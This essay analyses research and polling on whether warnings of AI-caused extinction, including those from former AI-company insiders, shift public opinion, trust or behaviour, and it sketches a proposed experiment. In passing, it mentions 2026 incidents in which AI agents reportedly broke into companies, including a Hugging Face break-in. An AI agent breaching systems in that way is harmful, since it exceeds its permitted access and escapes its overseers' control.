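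The experiments found no clear evidence that extinction stories distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these stories rated AI slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after the correction. The third found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Its figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. The third result is probably more reliable than the second, because the experiment had more participants and they rated every statement about each kind of risk instead of one picked at random.

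All the groups in the third experiment thought immediate harms, such as biased software, were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate a catastrophe above a serious harm.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss AI's present harms, at least in the same sitting. But the complaint that extinction warnings distract from those harms is often about newspapers and legislatures, which have a fixed amount of space and time. A reader can worry about both dangers at once, but senators who spend a two-hour hearing on superintelligence can't use that time to discuss deepfakes. The experiments also didn't vary who gave the warning.

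### Which message people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would get people to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote the paper for campaigners and openly argue for mobilising the public in favour of regulation. This aim doesn't make the research wrong, but it does affect what they measured.

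One study surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with weights to match the population on characteristics including age, education and 2024 vote. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly selected messages each time, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times. A message succeeded if respondents often picked it as the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The study did not record whether anyone took such action.

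Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30 in 100 readers to act, one about inequality 28, and one about extinction 26. The extinction message would rank last even though it worked nearly as well as the others. Every group in the study read a message, so the scores don't show whether an extinction message is better or worse than no message.

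The wording of a single message could also change the result for a whole theme. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it considerably lowered the theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues calculate that without it, respondents would have picked mental health messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. Three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and a named person's resignation letter might do better or worse than any of them.

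A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that people are ready to act. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely linked the threat of job loss with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The messages about children may be the better choice for a campaign, since their scores varied least from one wording to another.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thoughts of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to relate the danger to. The researchers acknowledge that they are applying findings from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the same is true of AI. The first reason fits poorly with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants read five extinction headlines in a row and rated the danger higher.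 If people routinely dismissed such messages to protect themselves, the ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. The third reason is more plausible, but the lack of experience may have become less of an obstacle since July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in gave people a real event to think of.

They advise campaigning on jobs and children and using the pressure to win independent audits, safety testing and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign might stall after winning something small, such as age limits on chatbots. A former insider who resigned over the risk of extinction but followed this advice would also be choosing words for their effect, and listeners who notice may doubt the insider's honesty.

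### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees' opinions changed at a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Soares made his case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

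Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming the companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times and whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) chose the same range twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

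This audience was very unusual. When researchers asked AI experts almost the same question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. People who attend an evening event for a book with that title are mostly interested already, so we can learn little from it about how an indifferent or hostile audience would respond. The results also exclude about half of those present, and the people who answered both surveys may have been the most engaged.

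Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This means that a split of 29 up and 6 down is 3,734 times more probable if each person who changes has a 29 in 35 chance of moving up than if the chances are even. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the cause is uncertain because nobody took the two surveys without hearing the talk. Outside news is also an unlikely explanation, since the surveys were only about an hour apart. Some people may have given the answer the speaker had just urged, out of politeness or to seem persuadable. Others may have answered differently because they were asked twice. Even if the event did change their minds, the surveys can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of Kestin's questions, and nobody checked later whether the change lasted.

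People who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject moved the most. Of these 15, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none moved up and two moved down. A plausible explanation is that newcomers have more to learn from a talk. However, the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just found the argument new and striking may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

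In a small pilot that Noah Wilson describes in an online post, participants spent about three minutes on average with educational material about catastrophic risks and then said whether their views had changed; 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. These figures are far more dramatic than any result from the randomised experiments, probably because it is easy to tell a researcher that his material made you think. The pilot measured people's impressions of how they had changed, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of separate answers given before and after.

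Counterarguments also seem to matter, and outside experiments people rarely hear a warning without them. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary and therefore weak evidence, AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. When they read only arguments for the risk, their estimates of an existential catastrophe rose by only 1.3% on average. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The answers also depended on whether participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but still moved towards Soares, perhaps because he was there to answer them.

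### Concern, policy and action

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they asked people to do different things.

| Study | What people had to do | Comparison | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rate the danger | People who read no headlines | Up by about a quarter of a point out of five |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Pick the strongest and weakest message | Messages on five other themes | Lowest average score |
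| Kestin and Soares | Estimate a probability | Their own answer an hour earlier | Up by about 6 percentage points |
| Wilson | Say whether their concern had changed | None | 79% said it had increased |

One message can raise more concern than another and still produce less action. Suppose an extinction warning makes 20 readers in 100 more worried, but only one of those 20 contacts a politician, because the rest can't think what to ask for. A message about chatbots and children worries only 10 readers in 100, but two of them contact a politician. The studies above could therefore be right both that extinction headlines raise ratings of the danger and that they rank last as a call to action.

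People can support regulating AI without being worried about it. In a poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In the same poll, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 9% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. At least 42% of adults must therefore have wanted regulation while worrying little. They could support a new agency as a routine precaution, as they do restaurant inspections.

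The measured level of worry is out of date. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, found that worry had been increasing. But the gap between the three outcomes remained in the spring of 2026, when AI was a priority for hardly any of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

Support for regulation is also now so high that an experiment may not detect any effect on it. Since 86% of adults already favour independent safety standards, a warning can persuade at most the remaining 14%, many of whom will be firm opponents. Experimenters could better measure changes in policy views by asking about something that divides people more evenly, such as a pause.

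Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their article concentrates on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Experiments have produced the least evidence about actual behaviour. All the studies described here took place before September 2026, so none of them shows how people respond to a warning now that many have heard of Coxon and the break-in.

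### Whom people say they trust

None of these studies tested whether people are more likely to listen to a warning because it comes from a former insider, but surveys have asked people whom they trust. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It reports that 69% of them included AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies, among their most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower.

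In the polling firm Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents trusted university researchers most, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One adult in five trusted nobody, including 35% of people who had never used AI and 29% of conservatives. The firm also tested respondents on what AI can already do, and the 15% who scored lowest trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits.

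The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding that the public trusts scientists over companies. The questionnaire also gave respondents descriptions of future AI, including a passage saying that many AI researchers expect a rapid transition to superhuman systems, potentially within weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. This could easily have made respondents more cautious, but it seems less likely to have changed whether they preferred a professor to an executive. Other polls with different sponsors have also found deep distrust of the companies.

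The 69% figure combines several kinds of source, so it doesn't mean that 69% trust university researchers. The written findings don't cover former employees, and it's unclear where respondents would rank them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike both issued warnings when they left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit, which would put him near the top of the list, while Leike joined Anthropic and would rank much lower as company staff. If the ranking reflects how people respond to warnings, a former insider's next job could matter as much as their last one.

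Academics may be the most trusted messengers, but they are not typically the most worried. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge a selection from 71 possible developments in AI. The experts consistently saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. This German study covered topics from medical diagnosis to warfare, so it doesn't measure fear of extinction. Still, a campaign looking for professors to repeat Coxon's warning would be choosing from a group that is generally calmer about AI than its audience.

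The same survey for the Future of Life Institute is another example of how a question's form affects where extinction ranks among AI risks. In it, 66% of respondents called potential human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Losing control scored the same, and no other risk on the list scored higher. Weeks later, extinction came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Survey respondents could endorse as many reasons as they liked, and all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, whereas participants in the message test had to choose.

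### Why some people reject an extinction warning

If many people reject warnings because they distrust the messenger, some might say so when asked for their reasons. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked Americans about a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed that May. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. About 31% of the new sample disagreed, and Moss and Sleegers sorted these respondents' written explanations by theme.

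| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of it | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, or said that climate change was more urgent. Rethink Priorities, where Moss and Sleegers did this work, points out that these people might still support action on AI. They objected to how AI was ranked against other problems, not necessarily to the claim that AI is dangerous. A warning that mentions no other danger would avoid that argument.

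The people who said "not yet" often treated that as a complete reply. One pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. This objection was somewhat persuasive in 2023, but it is harder to make now that AI agents have broken into a company. It also doesn't address most former insiders' warnings, which are about future systems.

None of the themes concerns the signatories' motives, but motives could still matter, because the question quoted the statement without naming anyone who signed it. Respondents who didn't know that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed it had no reason to suspect a sales pitch. Readers of a resignation thread, however, see the speaker's name first. The objections in the table do show that many people reject an extinction warning because of its content, and a more trustworthy speaker might make little difference to them.

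One early comparison hints that public support for a warning might depend on how its backers are described. In 2023, YouGov asked about a pause on some AI research using several wordings and found 58–61% support. One wording said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause. Rethink Priorities told its respondents that "some" technology leaders had called for it and others disagreed, and found 51% support. But one of YouGov's wordings also mentioned the opposing view and still got 60%. The surveys also used different samples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how the backers were described.

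### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same warning of AI catastrophe when it comes from a former employee, an executive, an academic or a politician. Researchers have run similar experiments on related subjects. In one American experiment from 2025, people read about AI's effect on the environment from either a scientist or a journalist. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI. Neither study shows how people weigh a warning from someone who has quit an AI company.

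In a basic experiment, participants would all read the same short warning, attributed by name and job to one of four speakers chosen at random. All four must be able to plausibly say it, for instance that AI may soon be able to improve itself beyond human control and that no company has a reliable way to keep it safe. The warning can't include what colleagues say in private, the most informative part of Coxon's thread, because an outside academic wouldn't know that. The speakers should be invented, because people would already have opinions about a real executive, and participants should be told this at the end. The politician's party should also vary at random. It would also be useful to compare these participants with a group that reads the warning without a named speaker and a group that reads no warning.

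When the speaker is a former employee, the experiment would vary two facts about the speaker independently. Half the readers would learn that the speaker gave up $2 million in shares by leaving, and half that the speaker kept them. Half would learn that the speaker now works for a rival AI company, and half that the speaker works for a non-profit. Earlier research on credibility suggests that giving up the shares should make the speaker seem more sincere but do less to make the warning seem correct. Readers would therefore need to be asked separately whether the speaker is sincere and whether the warning is true.

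#### How many people it would need

Suppose half of the readers in one group agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the researchers want to detect a speaker who raises this to 55%. Answers to a yes-or-no question vary most when opinion splits evenly, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per person. If there are *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is its typical fluctuation by chance, is

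√(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*) = √(0.5/*n*).

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the experiment would detect it only about half the time, because chance pushes the result down as often as up. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual target for an experiment's *power*, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting 5 percentage points equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

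0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.5/*n*), so *n* = 0.5 × (2.80 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,570 people per group.

Detecting a 2.5-point difference instead of a 5-point one takes four times as many people, or about 6,280 per group. Comparing many pairs of speakers raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers made five comparisons and used a stricter 1% significance threshold for each, they would need about 2,340 people per group to detect a 5-point difference.

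Varying two facts about the former employee takes no more participants than varying one, because the same people can serve in both comparisons. Of the 3,140 people who read the former employee's warning, 1,570 see a speaker who gave up shares and 1,570 see one who kept them. The same 3,140 are also split evenly between the two new employers. Adding 1,570 people for each of the other five groups makes 10,990 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost exactly that many for their three experiments, so an ordinary university team could run the study.

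Testing whether the two facts interact, for example whether giving up shares stops mattering once the speaker joins a rival, would require far more readers, because the estimate is a difference between two differences and has more sampling error. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 12,560 readers of the former employee's warning alone.

Another reason to use large samples when measuring actions is that few people take them. The experiment could end by offering every participant a button that sends a real message to their representative. If 2% of one group and 3% of another pressed it, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. They should also contact participants again a month later, since the advantage of a trusted source may fade by then.

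## Whether the warnings changed opinion or behaviour

Americans were already more worried than hopeful about AI when Jacob Coxon resigned, and answers to the questions that pollsters repeated in the same words before and after September 2026 changed by only a few points. Comparing different questions can easily suggest a larger change. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly. Labow reports that 64% of adults told AP-NORC in late September that it was developing too quickly. The five-point difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two organisations recruit different people and word the question differently, which could produce a gap of that size on a single day.

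### The American questions that pollsters repeated

Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times reports that 36% said yes in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest share so far. In that poll, 11% called the impact positive.

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference between them is

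√(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

To be statistically significant, a change would have to be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points. Using the poll's stated margin of error of 3 points raises the threshold to 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. The 3-point rise falls short of both. If opinion hadn't changed, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

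Opinion may still have changed, because the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. They rule out a ten-point rise but not a moderate one. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

Quinnipiac's result went the other way. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of late September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The two-point fall is also well within sampling error.

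Neither question is a very sensitive test of the warnings' effect, because Coxon wrote about what future systems might do, and someone who believed his whole thread could still say that AI is useful today. In response to another, more relevant Reuters/Ipsos question in October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same as in August 2025. This is probably the best evidence against a large change in belief, though the two polls were fourteen months apart, and opinion could have dipped and recovered in between.

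| What respondents said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | About the same as in October (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |

Pollsters could detect smaller changes by surveying the same people again. Suppose 1,277 people answer the Reuters question twice, and 10% of them switch to "negative" while 7% switch away from it. The net change is again 3 points, but the margin of error falls to about 2.3 points because people who give the same answer twice add no noise. AP-NORC and Pew maintain panels that would allow this.

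### Worry before most insiders left

In July 2023, Geoffrey Hinton was almost the only well-known insider to have left an AI company with a warning. That month, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Of the voters polled, 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 72% wanted to slow its development, while 8% wanted to speed it up.

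People can believe that AI "could eventually" be a threat without thinking the threat is likely or near, and few people in that spring's Rethink Priorities poll thought extinction likely within ten years. Still, the fear was widespread before Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike or Coxon had said anything in public. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording differs from the 2023 poll, so the two figures can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the autumn's warnings suddenly alarmed the public.

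Over a longer period, YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, it found that 46% of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned. That November the figure was 43%, according to YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey at the end of 2024 that used the same wording.

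Concern therefore fell by about ten points over a period that included the departures of Hinton, Kokotajlo and Leike and the Right to Warn letter. Part of the fall may come from question order, since in April 2023 YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause before it asked about concern, which could have made respondents more anxious. Even so, there is little sign that the early departures frightened the public. They had a much smaller audience than Coxon did, so the polling is weak evidence of what effect his thread could have.

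Concern rose again later in 2025, when YouGov found that more Americans feared AI would end the human race than in March, although no resignation in those months was nearly as famous as Coxon's. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were worried, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates had become much less worried, Americans as a whole were more worried than in 2023. But the increase took place over three years and had begun by 2025, so most of it could have happened before Coxon resigned.

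The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll on 18–21 September, implies a faster change than Quinnipiac or Reuters/Ipsos found. YouGov's respondents sign up to its panel themselves. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because the people who volunteer can be very unusual. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Self-selection is a weaker objection to a trend than to a single figure, because if a panel overstates worry by five points every time, the change between polls is still right. The change would be wrong if the news made worried people keener to answer surveys about AI.

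Another difficulty is that the question "how concerned are you" is ambiguous, as a commenter points out on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people answer based on how likely they think extinction is, and others based on how bad it would be. A warning such as Evan Hubinger's, which put the chance above 10%, should mainly affect the first group, and it might reassure people who had assumed a higher chance.

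### Britain

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's thread, and introduced its findings with that week's series of warnings. The headline doesn't give the size of the increase or when it began, and British worry had been growing for years. Tothemaonline's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article about research from King's College London, reports that the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%.

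Ipsos' *The British reserve* shows a similar trend, with the share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks falling from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos suggests that people may have found AI less impressive than the hype, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it will become too powerful. Since such a trend was already under way, pollsters would have expected to find Britons "increasingly worried" in September even if no one had resigned. To credit the warnings, they would need to show that worry had started to grow faster.

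They would also need a question whose answers could still change noticeably after a warning. YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Since most people were already concerned, a successful warning might mainly move people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, which the overall figure would not show.

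Soon after the May 2023 joint statement on extinction, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a jump in the share of Britons who named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share had been 5% when tracking began six years earlier. YouGov linked the jump to the warnings, but also to the release of ChatGPT since the previous survey.

By that autumn, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the fear was evidently not foremost in most people's minds. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, essentially unchanged since YouGov last asked. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. People can therefore come to rank AI among the most likely causes of human extinction and still seldom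 think about it.

### Following the news and believing it

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. The question was about the companies' calls, which came mostly from executives, so it doesn't measure how many people had heard of Coxon or any other former insider.

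Many Americans followed the story without accepting it. While 69% had followed the news, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact, so at least 30% had followed it without saying so. Some 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, so at least 14% had followed the calls for a slowdown without endorsing one.

Those who endorsed a slowdown may have wanted one before the warnings. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing down, compared with 55% in the September 2026 Reuters poll. Different wording could explain the gap, particularly as about a third of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer. But because a majority already favoured slowing down in 2023, the 2026 majority isn't evidence that Dario Amodei or Coxon persuaded anybody.

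Reuters/Ipsos could learn more by reporting opinion separately for people who followed the news and people who didn't. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to click on a story about it, so those who followed the news would probably be more worried even if the coverage had changed nobody's mind.

### Whether people used AI less

In a late-September poll by Opinium, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said this. The vast majority of those who had changed their habits had cut down rather than stopped. Priya Minhas of Opinium concluded that the warnings were affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

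Many of these people may have been cutting down anyway. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published two months before Coxon resigned, found that 42% of people in Britain deliberately limited their AI use. According to Tothemaonline, the most common reasons were worries about privacy, security and following the rules, cited by a combined 29%, followed by a preference for familiar ways of working, at 22%. Everyone in Opinium's quarter could also be among the 42%. Someone who had been avoiding chatbots since the spring for privacy reasons, and who then heard that AI might kill everyone, could sincerely tell a pollster that the warnings were the reason.

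People are also poor judges of why they changed their habits, and a question that mentions the warnings suggests a respectable reason for the change. Noah Wilson's pilot study had the same weakness.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, found that half of Britons still used AI every week, and that their concerns, especially about privacy and trust, did not appear to be stopping regular use. This is evidence against a mass boycott, but it doesn't contradict Opinium's findings. Suppose that, out of 100 Britons, 21 cut down and 3 stopped. If the 21 went from using a chatbot daily to three times a week, they would all still be weekly users, and the weekly share would fall by at most 3 points. Such a fall would be hard to distinguish from chance using two polls of 2,000 people each.

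The companies could determine whether behaviour changed by comparing how many messages British users sent in August and in October. No company seems to have published these figures, so the evidence for a change is all self-reported.

The higher figure among the young is more believable than it may seem. Young people have more AI use to cut, and the King's research found that Generation Z, which uses AI more often than older generations, is also more likely to see more risks than benefits and to limit its use on purpose. Worry has not kept people away from AI in the past. *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a TechTrenches blog post by a software manager, cites Gallup figures showing that 15% of American workers used AI at work every day in spring 2026, up from 4% in 2023. Americans grew more worried about AI over the same years. Some of those workers may have had little choice, and in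 the King's research 70% said avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the resignations

Even a ten-point rise in the Reuters figure would not have shown that Coxon caused it, because the people who answered in September had also heard about Anthropic's latest break-in, Amodei's call for a slowdown and local disputes over data centres. Donald Trump's "hoax" remark may have calmed some of them and alarmed others.

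Fear for jobs had been growing for longer. In 2026, before the September warnings, Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Among those under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment in general, up 13 points from a year earlier, and that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk.

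These influences don't all move opinion in the same direction. TechTrenches cites a count of American job cuts by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts in the first ten months of 2026 but for only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly total of the year. If better news about jobs made people less worried about AI while the warnings made them more worried, a poll could show no change even though both had an effect.

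When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This suggests that much of the worry was not about what Coxon described. The former insiders talk mostly about losing control of the systems, so a public that had taken its fears from them would probably have been more concerned about autonomous agents.

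A daily poll could have come closer to an answer. Coxon posted on the evening of 8 September and Amodei published his essay on the 12th, so for three full days people could have heard of the resignation but not the essay. Comparing interviews from 9–11 September with those from 5–7 September would exclude the effects of the essay, the hoax remark and the slow growth of job fears. Reliably detecting a 5-point change would require about 1,570 people in each period. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of the resignation from that of the new break-in, and it would show only the first reaction.

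It is also unclear how long any reaction lasted. Roser's comparison of five American surveys was published on 16 November, but its most recent poll was taken from 9 to 13 October, before David Robinson appeared on 60 Minutes and Zarkesh published his letter.

### Why Americans are gloomier than most

A survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft found that most people in the world view AI positively and expect it to improve life in their country. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Anxiety was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup calls this the paradox of the anxious West, and its senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell said the researchers can't yet explain it.

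The technology publication 404 Media suggested that Americans may have been influenced by AI enthusiasts and company employees who keep saying that AI could destroy all life on Earth, and by expert estimates that put the chance at 10%.

The list of anxious countries gives this some support. English is an official or everyday language in nearly all of them, and most Dutch people speak it, so their residents can read an American researcher's thread on the day it appears. An Ipsos survey also found unusually high anxiety across the English-speaking countries. In Britain, 62% of people said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. But these countries also have many office jobs that AI might replace, which would explain the pattern equally well.

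Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Pew asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Roser notes that people who were more concerned than excited already outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. Almost no former insiders had warned the public by then. By June 2026, before Coxon resigned, the figures were 52% and 9%, or more than five to one. Statements from inside the industry may have contributed to that increase, but Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* also reports that worry about jobs has risen over the years.

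France also fits the theory poorly. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* gives the French results of the September poll for Politico. Some 62% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and of the six Western countries polled, only Germany and Spain were clearly less worried. About half of the French thought that people in AI laboratories who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, and a quarter thought the warnings were marketing. The American figures were almost the same. The French had thus heard the warnings and believed them about as readily as Americans did, yet Gallup did not single out France as one of the most anxious countries.

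Gallup asked about AI's effect on life in general, though, and people can expect better hospitals and still see some risk of extinction. The results in Egypt and Palestine are even harder to explain by the warnings, since people there had less exposure to American technology workers than the Dutch or the Irish but were more negative than either. The insiders' statements may be one reason for Americans' pessimism, but probably not the main one. Gallup could test whether the warnings matter in its next survey by first asking people in each country whether they have heard them, then asking how they feel about AI.
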